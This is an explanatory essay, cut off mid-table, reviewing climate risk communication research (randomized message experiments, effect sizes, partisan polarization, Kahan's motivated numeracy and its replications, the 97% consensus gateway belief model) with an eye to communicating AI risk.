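# Climate risk communication, political polarization and what they imply for messages about AI risk

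## Two public warnings and how responses to them are measured

Risk communication is the practice of informing people about dangers and the study of how they respond. Climate change is among its most studied subjects. For decades, psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have tested who believes the planet is warming when told so, who worries about it, who supports a carbon tax, and who does anything that takes time or money. A second warning, about advanced artificial intelligence, has since reached a wide public, and it poses many of the same problems for communicators. Whether the climate findings are useful for communicating AI risk depends partly on the content of the two warnings and partly on what the climate studies measured.

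The climate warning comes from scientists and from the bodies that review their work for governments. The *Headline Statements* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, say that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming and that every further increment of warming makes multiple hazards worse. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 level by 2025. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) judges the evidence of present and future harm to be "beyond scientific dispute".

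The AI warning comes from researchers and, unusually for a warning about a product, from people who build it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that these warnings revived an old dispute over whether AI could escape human control at all.

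Both warnings are conditional. The National Academies committee expects climate change to become more severe with every ton of greenhouse gas emitted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of AI risk depend on how companies build the systems and how societies govern them, and so are not fixed. Both warnings therefore come with requests. The climate request is to cut emissions, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the most advanced AI work. The warnings differ more in their evidence. Thermometers record the warming, whereas human extinction or a permanent loss of control would have no precedent, so a message about AI has to rely more on forecasts.

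### What a message can change

A message can affect readers in several ways, so researchers who measure different outcomes can reach opposite conclusions about it. The table below lists the outcomes in rough order, from what people think experts believe to what people will work or pay for. The quoted statements, the sharing measure and the tree-planting task come from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in 63 countries. The examples of intentions come from *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in the United States.

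| Outcome | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Perceived expert agreement | Estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming |
| Personal belief | Rate statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity" |
| Worry | Rate how worried they are about climate change |
| Policy support | Rate statements such as "I support raising carbon taxes on gas/fossil fuels/coal" |
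| Intention | Commit to flying less or to attending a climate march |
| Sharing | Choose whether they would post a fact about food and emissions on social media |
| Costly behavior | Screen pages of numbers, with one real tree planted for each page they finish |

A message can change people's estimates of scientific agreement without changing what they do, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and another 1,000 read nothing about the climate. Afterwards, the first group estimates scientific agreement at 85% on average, and the second at 70%. Belief in human-caused warming averages 76 out of 100 in the first group and 74 in the second, worry averages 61 and 60, and 12% of each group donate part of their payment to a climate charity. Whether the message succeeded depends on whether its purpose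 was to correct an estimate or to raise money. Everyone in the example could be rational. One reader may have believed in human-caused warming all along and learned only that scientists do too. Another may be newly convinced but still think that a three-dollar donation changes nothing.

People also promise more than they do. Among participants in Goldwert and colleagues' study who saw no message, 79% were likely to commit to flying less, 73% to moving their money out of banks that invest in fossil fuels, and 65% to attending climate marches. Only 49% made a real donation to an environmental organization, and 41% wrote a letter to their political representative, which the researchers then delivered. These rates don't strictly follow difficulty, though, since just 19% reported signing a petition and 16% shared a video online, both of which sound easier than writing to a politician.

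### Experiments and the size of an effect

A survey that only records people's answers can show that people who worry more about the climate also donate more, but it cannot show that worry made them donate, since a person's politics or friends might cause both. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data from the 63-country experiment, criticizes much of the earlier work for relying on such correlational methods, which could not identify what causes climate action.

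A randomized experiment assigns people by chance either to see the message or to join a control group, which sees no message or something irrelevant. In the 63-country experiment, the control group read a passage from a literary text. Random assignment means the groups should be similar in politics, age, mood and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

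Percentages and ratings in the results are easy to misread. If 40% of the control group and 44% of the message group support a carbon tax, support is 4 percentage points, or 10%, higher in the message group. The second figure sounds much more impressive, but both describe the same difference. In the experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, the best message for belief raised the average rating by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this figure doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The best message for sharing raised the proportion of people willing to post by 12.1 percentage points. The two effects can't be compared directly, because one is a change in an average rating and the other is a change in the proportion of people. Belief also had little room to rise, since it already averaged 85.7 out of 100, and many of the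 messages had their largest effect on belief among people who were unsure.

To compare outcomes on different scales, researchers often use Cohen's *d*. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose that the control group averages 60 on a worry scale, the message group averages 63, and the standard deviation is 20:

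*d* = (63 − 60) / 20 = 0.15

If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the message worries more than about 56% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. If people's answers were closer together, with a standard deviation of 10, the same three points would give a *d* of 0.30. Goldwert and colleagues report results both in points and as *d*, and the same six-point rise corresponds to a *d* of 0.16 for political advocacy, 0.21 for financial advocacy and 0.26 for personal lifestyle commitments. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist for whom the measure is named, suggested that a *d* of roughly 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

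*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested a message about the agreement among climate scientists in a sample of 10,527 people. The message reduced misperceptions of that agreement by a *d* of 0.47. Its effect on personal beliefs was only 0.06 to 0.10, roughly an eighth to a fifth as large. Its effect on worry was 0.05, but this result is doubtful because the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.01 to 0.10 and so includes zero. The study found no direct effect on support for public action.

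### Mediation

When a message does reach the upper rungs, researchers use mediation analysis to study how. It splits the message's effect into an indirect effect, which runs through an intermediate change called the mediator, and a direct effect, which is the remainder. Suppose a message raises perceived expert agreement by 15 points, and among people who saw the same message, each extra point of perceived agreement goes with 0.1 points more belief. The indirect effect is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 points. If belief rose by 2 points in total, the direct effect is the other 0.5.

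The 15 points are more trustworthy than the 0.1 because they come from random assignment. Nobody assigned participants a level of perceived agreement, so the 0.1 has the same weakness as any correlation in a survey. People who already believed in climate change may have been readier to accept the figure about scientists. If a message changes trust, worry and perceived agreement all at once, it is even harder to attribute its effect to any one of them.

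Goldwert and colleagues faced this difficulty with their most consistently effective message, which described successful climate campaigns and the happiness and friendships people can gain by joining one. Their mediation analyses and follow-up studies suggested that the message worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that action achieves something (efficacy), although both parts of the message mattered. They call this work exploratory. The follow-up studies help because changing a suspected mediator separately in an experiment tests the mechanism better than a mediation analysis alone.

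### Preregistration and megastudies

A researcher who measures a dozen outcomes and can freely choose how to analyze them can nearly always find something that looks like an effect. Preregistration limits that freedom because researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* has such a plan. Goldwert and colleagues preregistered three combined measures of public, political and financial advocacy. When their planned statistical model failed to run properly, they used a simpler one and reported the change. Their separate analysis of real letters and donations was exploratory, which matters because these actions take effort or money. In that analysis, a message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which would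 take the proportion of letter writers from 41% to roughly 47%. This result is promising, but it needs replication more than the preregistered results do.

In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the study plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. *How Affinity With Places Affects the Indirect Experience of Climate Extreme Weather* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2025) is one example. Its journal accepted the plan in April 2023 and received the full paper that July. Editors who have made this commitment cannot reject a study because its message had no effect, so studies of ineffective messages are more likely to be published. The trust-in-scientists plan cites one such study, by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

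A megastudy tests many messages at once on one sample with the same outcome measures. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* argues for this side-by-side testing on the grounds that, when separate teams test separate messages, one message may look better only because its team recruited different people, asked different questions or ran the study at a different time of year. Vlasceanu and colleagues removed those differences by randomly assigning 59,440 people to one of 11 interventions or a control group and measuring the same four outcomes for everyone.

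Different interventions worked best for different outcomes. Making climate change feel closer in place and time increased belief the most. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 points out of 100, and provoking negative emotions increased sharing the most. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it. The study's design may partly explain this, because the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and tired participants may have had little patience left for screening numbers. Five interventions did increase planting after adjustment for time spent, but an adjustment made after the fact is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. A donation would be a cleaner test because it takes money but hardly any time.

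Testing many messages also makes it more likely that some will appear to work by chance. Goldwert and colleagues compared 17 messages with a control group on four kinds of outcome in a sample of 31,324 Americans, which makes 68 comparisons. Even if no message worked, three or four comparisons would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers corrected for this, and several of the weaker results were no longer statistically significant. They also adjusted for the "winner's curse": the top-ranked message probably benefited from luck as well as merit, so its measured effect tends to be too large. The team contacted participants again two weeks later, but only 25% replied, too few to tell whether the effects lasted.

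### Polarization and partisan sorting

Polarization means that groups' views on a question move further apart, which can happen even if the public's average view stays the same. Partisan sorting means that views come to line up with party membership, whether or not the average changes. The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give a particular answer to a survey question. In the hypothetical country below, the two parties have equal numbers of supporters.

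| | Party A supporters who worry | Party B supporters who worry | Whole public | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 55% | 45% | 50% | 10 points |
| Year 10 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |

The national figure has barely changed in ten years, but worry has become a fairly good predictor of how a person votes.

Two different histories could have produced these numbers. People may have changed their minds, with 25 of every 100 supporters of Party A starting to worry and 25 of every 100 supporters of Party B ceasing to. Or people may have kept their opinions and changed parties, with 25 worried people leaving Party B for Party A, and 25 unworried people going the other way, for every 100 supporters on each side. In both histories, views have sorted by party and the parties have polarized. Researchers can tell the two apart only by interviewing the same people more than once. Opinion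 can also polarize along lines other than party. If worry rose in the cities and fell in the countryside, but both parties had the same mix of urban and rural supporters, the partisan gap would not change.

A message can widen the partisan gap even if it makes supporters of both parties more worried. For example, if it raises worry by 8 points among supporters of Party A and by 2 points among supporters of Party B, the gap grows by 6 points. To test whether a message divides people, an experimenter therefore has to compare its effects on each party, which requires a considerably larger sample than measuring the average effect.

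## Lack of knowledge or loyalty to one's group: two explanations of climate disbelief

The information deficit model is the assumption that people reject scientific findings because they lack knowledge. On this view, most people never learned enough science to follow the technical evidence for climate change, so they rely on quick impressions, which make a slow and distant danger seem minor. The remedy would be to teach more science and explain it better.

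If the model is right, surveys should show that concern about climate change rises with scientific knowledge. They should also show that better-informed members of different political groups disagree less than other members do, because their views would all be moving toward what the evidence shows.

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, proposed a rival explanation, that people judge evidence in ways that keep them in line with their own group's views. He calls this identity-protective cognition, and on his account better-informed members of opposing groups may disagree more. He uses the term cultural cognition for the form this takes in disputes about risk, where people tend to see whatever their group already disapproves of as dangerous.

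### Kahan's argument

The argument starts from the premise that one person's opinion has very little effect on the climate. If a voter in Ohio wrongly decides that warming is natural, next year's emissions will be the same as if she had been right, so her mistake does her no harm.

But her friends and colleagues may care a great deal what she thinks. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives two hypothetical examples, an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about climate change and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Their colleagues might shun them.

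If people gain nothing from being right but are penalized for disagreeing with those around them, they do best to believe what their group believes. Kahan's last premise is that people do this, mostly without noticing, by looking for support for their group's view and for faults in the evidence against it. People who are good with numbers are better able to do this, so the most capable reasoners should disagree the most on a question that divides groups.

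On this account, each person behaves sensibly, but the result is bad for everyone because people who reason this way will be slow to agree on dangers they share. Kahan limits the theory to the few facts that have become signs of group membership, often because party leaders took sides on them. It doesn't apply to whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, because people don't lose friends over that question. Where a fact does signal membership, he doubts that clearer information, including about how many scientists agree, will settle the dispute.

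### Science literacy and concern

The 2012 study tested both explanations on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered true-or-false science questions and 14 mathematical word problems, which measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information.

Two further scales covered worldview. The hierarchy scale measured attitudes toward social rank, and people scored as more hierarchical if they disagreed with statements such as "We need to dramatically reduce inequalities between the rich and the poor". The individualism scale measured views on how far society may interfere with personal choices. Kahan expected hierarchical individualists to doubt environmental risks, because accepting them invites restrictions on industry. He expected egalitarian communitarians, who are more suspicious of industry,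 to accept these risks readily.

People with higher science literacy or numeracy were not more concerned about climate change. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. Numeracy accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern. Concern differed far more by worldview. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

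The gap between the two groups was also wider among people who scored higher on science and numeracy. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Kahan and colleagues found the same widening for nuclear power.

This finding is a problem for the information deficit model, but a smaller one than the finding's fame suggests. Even the correlation of −0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in concern, so people with low scores must have disagreed strongly too. The science questions tested general knowledge, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, rather than knowledge of the climate, so the study cannot show that learning about the climate has no effect on people's concern. Because it only recorded people's answers, it also could not show that reasoning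 ability caused the wider gap. Kahan and colleagues said that their interpretation needed experimental testing.

### The skin-cream problem

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues ran such an experiment the following year, described in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented medical trial and asked whether people who used a new skin cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) reproduce the numbers in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. The last column, which participants did not see, contains the answer.

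| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 83.6% |

People who used the cream did worse than people who didn't, but seeing this requires comparing the percentage of each group that got better. The raw counts can make the cream look effective. Among its users, 223 got better and only 75 got worse, but this comparison ignores the people who recovered without it. More users than non-users got better, 223 against 107, only because there were more than twice as many users.

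Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public. In one version, crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of the cities without one. At a glance the ban still seems to work, because crime fell in 223 of the cities that adopted it. A liberal Democrat may welcome that impression and stop there, while a conservative Republican has a reason to look again and will find the correct answer if he can do the arithmetic. Half of the participants saw the column headings "crime decreased" and "crime increased" swapped, which made the correct answer welcome to Democrats and the tempting one welcome to Republicans.

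Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. On the skin-cream version, 75% of those in roughly the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly, whatever their politics. On the gun-control version, only 57% of that group did. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their side than when it suited the other. For partisans with low numeracy, the difference was 25 points.

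The claim that numeracy makes partisan bias worse rests on the 20-point difference between those two figures. The margin of error is 16 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. About 110 people were in the top tenth for numeracy, and about 55 of them would have seen a gun-control table, split between two versions and two parties. The statistical model also used everyone else's answers, but this is still a small sample for such an influential result.

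The researchers also found, without having predicted it, that people of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants, of varied politics, already expected a ban to fail. If so, people's expectations affected how they read the table, apart from any effect of their political side.

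*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that Kahan's own description of numerate partisans doesn't involve motivated reasoning. In that description, partisans who dislike the first answer check it and reason correctly, while those who like it don't bother. On this reading, motivation affects only whether they reason further. If partisans merely stop too early, showing them the percentages might help, whereas people who twist evidence would twist percentages too.

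### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies have tested whether people read a table more accurately when the answer suits their side, and whether this bias grows with numeracy. The second claim is the distinctive part of Kahan's theory.

Connor and colleagues gave 746 mostly British participants a version about whether a strict immigration policy reduced radicalization. Political outlook affected the answers, but the bias was no larger among more numerate participants. This is weak evidence against Kahan, because the team had planned for 1,600 participants and could have missed a small effect with fewer. The numeracy test was also too easy to separate good reasoners from excellent ones, since participants averaged 5.4 correct answers out of 7. In addition, everyone had to spend ten minutes researching the topic online beforehand.

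Reviewers disagree about how well the finding has replicated. Connor and colleagues counted four successful replications, one of them by Kahan and a co-author with 1,596 participants. Three years later, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) listed one success by an independent team, an Australian study about climate change, along with six failures and three mixed results. It classed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), one of the failures, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans even on masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

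Kahan has replied that some of these studies could not have found the effect. He mainly criticized a conference paper by Ballarini and Sloman, which reported a failure to replicate his result with only 55 participants, few of them conservative. In emails that the statistician Andrew Gelman published in *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan argued that the sample was too small and too uniform in politics and numeracy to test his result. Sloman answered that each participant had completed more tasks and that the results showed the opposite pattern to Kahan's. Gelman agreed with Kahan that the word "replicate" was wrong. Kahan was right about that study, but his objection doesn't apply to large, representative samples.

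Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet it. They used a national probability sample of 2,355 Americans, more than twice the size of the original sample, and one of the original authors confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Participants saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but this advantage was practically the same at every level of numeracy. More numerate people were more accurate, including when the answer went against their politics.

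On gun control alone, the pattern was nearly the reverse of Kahan's. The bias was 19 points among less numerate participants and 2 points among more numerate ones, although chance could explain the difference. Only about 470 people saw each topic, so the gun-control result alone is no more precise than the original. The combined result is much stronger, and it leaves good evidence that partisans misread unwelcome data but little evidence that skill with numbers makes this bias worse.

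### The price of disagreeing

Kahan's theory also holds only if being accurate does the individual no good and disagreeing with the group does them serious harm. One voter's belief can hardly change the climate, but that doesn't show that accuracy is useless to the voter. A farmer planting an orchard or a couple buying a house by the sea can lose money by being wrong about the climate. And when a mistake would do them no harm, people may just not think about the question, which would lead to ignorance rather than loyalty.

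The evidence for a social penalty is weaker. The refinery worker and the professor are hypothetical, and the 2012 study did not measure what happens to people who disagree with their friends. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) found that most Republicans in its samples believed in human-caused climate change. It also cites a Pew survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes at least somewhat to warming. A group is unlikely to expel many people for a belief that half its members hold. The penalty could still be severe in smaller communities, such as a workplace or a church, and surveys of whole parties would miss it.

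Kahan's best evidence that answers can express identity comes from a question about evolution. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, religious Americans with average science comprehension had about a 30% chance of agreeing that humans developed from earlier species, compared with 80% for similar nonreligious people. The difference disappeared when the question began with "According to the theory of evolution", so religious participants evidently knew what the theory says. Kahan concludes that the original question measures identity rather than knowledge. He reports that Americans of different cultural outlooks also disagree little about what climate science has found.

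This is a problem for the information deficit model, because people who can state a finding correctly cannot be rejecting it out of ignorance. But it doesn't establish that they are protecting their standing in their group, because someone who sincerely thinks biologists are mistaken would answer both questions the same way.

### How many scientific questions divide by party

Climate change may be a poor guide to how people think about science in general. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two American samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 contested topics, including vaccines, nuclear power, genetically modified food and homeopathy. A separate group had rated all of them as politically divisive. Opinions varied widely, but on most topics Democrats and Republicans gave similar ranges of answers. Only answers about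 global warming and a question on biological sex correlated with political outlook at above 0.2 in both samples.

Basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of agreement with scientists across the 17 topics, as the information deficit model would suggest. Global warming was an exception. Belief in it correlated with scientific knowledge at only 0.05 in one sample and 0.15 in the other, but with party at −0.45 and −0.27. Republicans were less likely to believe in it.

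The researchers also combined several tests of careful thinking into one score. Kahan's theory implies that higher scores should push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. No topic showed this pattern in both samples, though global warming, evolution and the Big Bang showed it in the larger one. This is less damaging to Kahan than it may appear, because he always said that few facts become markers of group identity, and he would have named these three. But the result does count against using climate change as the model for every scientific dispute.

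Pennycook and colleagues then tried to strengthen the political motive. In two experiments, they asked some participants to view arguments about climate change "through a political lens". In the second experiment, the instruction widened the partisan gap overall, mainly among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking. High scorers were already more divided without the instruction, and the instruction tended to bring them closer together. Kahan's theory predicts the reverse. But a researcher's instruction is a weak substitute for pressure from one's friends, and reflective people may have responded to it by being more careful.

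### Reasoning from what one already believes

Climate opinion seems to divide more sharply among capable reasoners, but they may not be defending their party. Bago, Rand and Pennycook propose that people try to be accurate and judge new claims against what they already believe. More thought would then bring their judgments closer to their prior beliefs, which would look like party loyalty because those beliefs overlap with their party's.

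To test this, the researchers varied how much people could think. In two studies, of 1,007 and 1,266 Americans, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 with three arguments for human-caused climate change and three against it. Some had unlimited time, while others had 28 seconds per argument and had to hold a pattern of five dots in memory, which left them little capacity to reflect. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, whereas earlier studies had compared good and poor reasoners, who differ in many other ways.

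Time to think mattered for the arguments against human-caused climate change, as the table shows.

| Change in agreement with contrary arguments, with time to think | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who believed in climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| People who did not | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who believed in it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who did not | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Republicans who accepted climate change became more critical of these arguments against it when they had time to reflect, just as other believers did. If reflection led people to side with their party, these Republicans should have agreed with the arguments more. Once the researchers accounted for prior belief, reflection had no detectable effect on the partisan gap. It also did not significantly change how people rated the arguments for climate change, perhaps because these were more familiar and people had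 already made up their minds about them.

The finding is strong evidence about what thinking does in the moment, but weak evidence about where people's prior beliefs came from. The researchers did not assign those beliefs, and the first study measured them after presenting the arguments, which may have changed them. Bago and colleagues accept that political motives could have shaped the beliefs years earlier. They also note that denial may be part of some Republicans' identity but not others', in which case the Republicans who moved toward the contrary arguments were protecting an identity.

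### When distrust looks like loyalty

People who reject evidence because they distrust its source can behave just like people who reject it because it threatens their group. Suppose two people read a report that humans are causing global warming, written by a laboratory neither has heard of. Before reading it, the first thinks this is 90% likely and the second thinks it is 10% likely. Both think there is a 50% chance that the laboratory is reliable, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise its reports are no better than a coin toss.

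For the doubtful reader, the chance that the laboratory is reliable and reports human-caused warming is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chance that it is unreliable and reports the same thing is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After seeing the report, he should put the chance that the laboratory is reliable at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%. The other figures also come from Bayes' theorem.

| | Convinced reader | Doubtful reader |
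|---|---|---|
| Belief in human-caused warming, before and after | 90% → 96% | 10% → 25% |
| Trust in the laboratory, before and after | 50% → 64% | 50% → 17% |

Neither reader has a group to please, and both shift their beliefs toward the report's conclusion. Yet if a researcher asked them only how credible the report was, each would appear to be defending a side. A reader who thought that scientists would report human-caused warming whether or not it was true would not change their beliefs at all. That response can be rational and still wrong, because the scientists may not deserve the reader's distrust.

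In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of reasoning in a representative sample of 2,545 Americans. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, they rated their own belief, the scientists' skill at finding the truth, and the scientists' bias, meaning their tendency to state a position regardless of the evidence. They rated scientists who accepted the consensus separately from those who rejected it.

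Republicans gave the dissenting scientists more credit than Democrats did, so the parties differed on who counted as a good expert, but they responded to higher agreement in broadly similar ways. Among the 847 people who received no other information, each additional percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on average. Higher agreement also made scientists who accepted the consensus seem both more skilled and more biased. People can take near-unanimity as a sign that experts have found the truth or that they are all under the same pressure, and many seem to have considered both.

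A mediation analysis attributed about 45% of the total effect on belief to changed perceptions of scientists, mainly of their skill. The share was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so its size is very uncertain. Orchinik and colleagues also report that 54% of participants lowered their belief when agreement rose from 97% to 99%. At the average rate, such a small step should raise belief by only half a point out of 100, so ordinary imprecision in people's ratings would push many answers down.

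The study also included an experiment on perceptions of scientists. Reading a paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief in climate change by 2.4 points and the perceived skill of scientists who accept the consensus by 2.1 points, even though the paragraph did not directly address whether humans are changing the climate. This suggests that doubts about scientists keep some people from believing in climate change and that information can reduce those doubts, although people may also have taken the history as evidence about the climate.

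To separate loyalty from distrust, researchers would need an experiment that changes people's motives without changing what they know. They could choose a question on which nobody has an opinion, such as whether an invented coating stops pipes from rusting, and show everyone the same record of a laboratory's past successes and errors. They would tell a random half of the participants that most supporters of their party say the coating works, and the other half that most say it fails. Because people can reasonably treat the opinions of those they trust as evidence, the researchers would add that these supporters picked their answers by tossing a coin. Everyone would then read the laboratory's report that the coating fails. If participants whose party backed the coating found the report less credible than the others did, a concern for accuracy could not explain the difference.

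A null result would be harder to interpret, because people's views on rusty pipes don't signal which political group they belong to. A companion experiment could therefore ask about climate change and vary whether participants expect fellow party supporters to see their answers. The partisan gap should be wider in public than in private if it comes from fear of disapproval, but the same in both if it comes from distrust of scientists. Researchers would still have to check whether the audience had changed what participants believed or only what they were willing to say.

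## Telling people that scientists agree

If people doubt climate change because they think scientists are divided, then telling them that scientists agree might change their minds. Climate campaigners have relied on this idea for well over a decade, usually by saying that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition implies that people whose group rejects the finding will discount this message, which could then divide the public further. Researchers have since tested the message on tens of thousands of people.

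### What the 97% counts

Researchers have measured scientific agreement by surveying scientists and reviewing their publications. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites both kinds of study and concludes that at least 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. Estimates from the peer-reviewed literature now range from 97% to 99.9%.

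The best-known review, by John Cook and colleagues in 2013, classified the abstracts (summaries) of scientific papers and calculated the percentage that agreed humans are causing the warming, counting only abstracts that took a position on the cause. Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 abstracts don't mention the cause, 388 attribute the warming to humans, and 12 deny or doubt that humans are responsible. The result would be 388 / 400 = 97%. Leaving out the 600 is reasonable, because a biologist writing about coral has no need to restate the cause of warming. But the 97% is a share of the papers that address the question, so a scientist who wrote fifty of them has more influence on the result than one who wrote two, a problem that surveys of scientists don't have.

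The claim that scientists agree on, that humans are changing the climate, is also narrow. It doesn't cover how bad the damage will be or what governments should do. In a separate survey of IPCC authors, 88% said climate change is a crisis.

### The consensus gap

The consensus gap is the difference between the share of experts who agree on a claim and the share the public thinks agree. The Americans in the 2015 study initially put scientific agreement at 67% on average, a gap of 30 percentage points. In a national survey the year before, only 12% of Americans put agreement at 90% or higher. More recent estimates from six European countries range from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland.

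The gap was smaller in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, where the average estimate was 85%, ranging from 76% in the Chinese sample to nearly 90% in the German one. The researchers recruited mainly through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, and 68% of participants had a university degree, so the general public in these countries probably underestimates the agreement more than the participants did.

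### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden and colleagues proposed that correcting the gap opens the way to other changes, and called their theory the gateway belief model. It is a chain with two steps after the message has done its immediate work:

**97% message → perceived agreement → personal beliefs and worry → support for public action**

In the first step, people who now think that more scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry more. In the second step, those beliefs and that worry increase their support for action. The theory relies on two rules of thumb people use when they can't check a claim themselves: experts can be trusted, and a view most experts share is probably correct. It also predicts that the effect will get smaller with each step, because the message doesn't mention policy.

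To test the model, the researchers asked 1,104 Americans the same climate questions twice, mixed in with questions on other topics. In between, most participants saw the 97% figure in one of ten forms, such as a plain sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. A control group read entertainment news instead.

The message raised perceived scientific agreement by 12.8 points. For each later link in the chain, the researchers published a coefficient, which is the number of points one answer tends to rise when another rises by one point. All scales run from 0 to 100.

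| Link in the chain | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement → belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Perceived agreement → belief that humans cause it | 0.15 |
| Perceived agreement → worry | 0.07 |
| Belief that it is happening → worry | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it → worry | 0.13 |
| Belief that it is happening → support for action | 0.08 |
| Belief that humans cause it → support for action | 0.08 |
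| Worry → support for action | 0.19 |

Multiplying along each route and adding the routes together gives the effect at each stage:

- Belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.54
- Belief that humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.92
- Worry: (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.54 × 0.07) + (1.92 × 0.13) = 1.25
- Support for action: (1.54 × 0.08) + (1.92 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) = 0.51

A 12.8-point increase in perceived scientific agreement therefore raises support for action by about half a point. At the same rate, closing the 30-point gap would add only 1.2 points.

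The before-and-after averages in the same paper look more impressive. Belief that climate change is happening rose by 3.9 points, belief in human causation by 4.0, worry by 4.5 and support for action by 1.7. Readers could easily mistake these changes for the effect of the message.

### Kahan's objections and the reply

*The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan's reanalysis of the study's public data, showed that the published averages, except the one for perceived agreement, don't measure the effect of the message. They combine people who saw the message with a control group who read about Star Wars. Support rose by 1.91 points among the 989 people who saw a message and fell by 0.21 among the 115 in the control group. The weighted average of the two is 1.69, which is the published figure.

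The relevant measure is how much more the message group changed than the control group. The table shows this difference alongside the published averages and the results of multiplying along the chain.

| Change in points | Published average | Control group | Message group minus control | Through the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement | +12.7 | 0.0 | +12.8 | +12.8 |
| Climate change is happening | +3.9 | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
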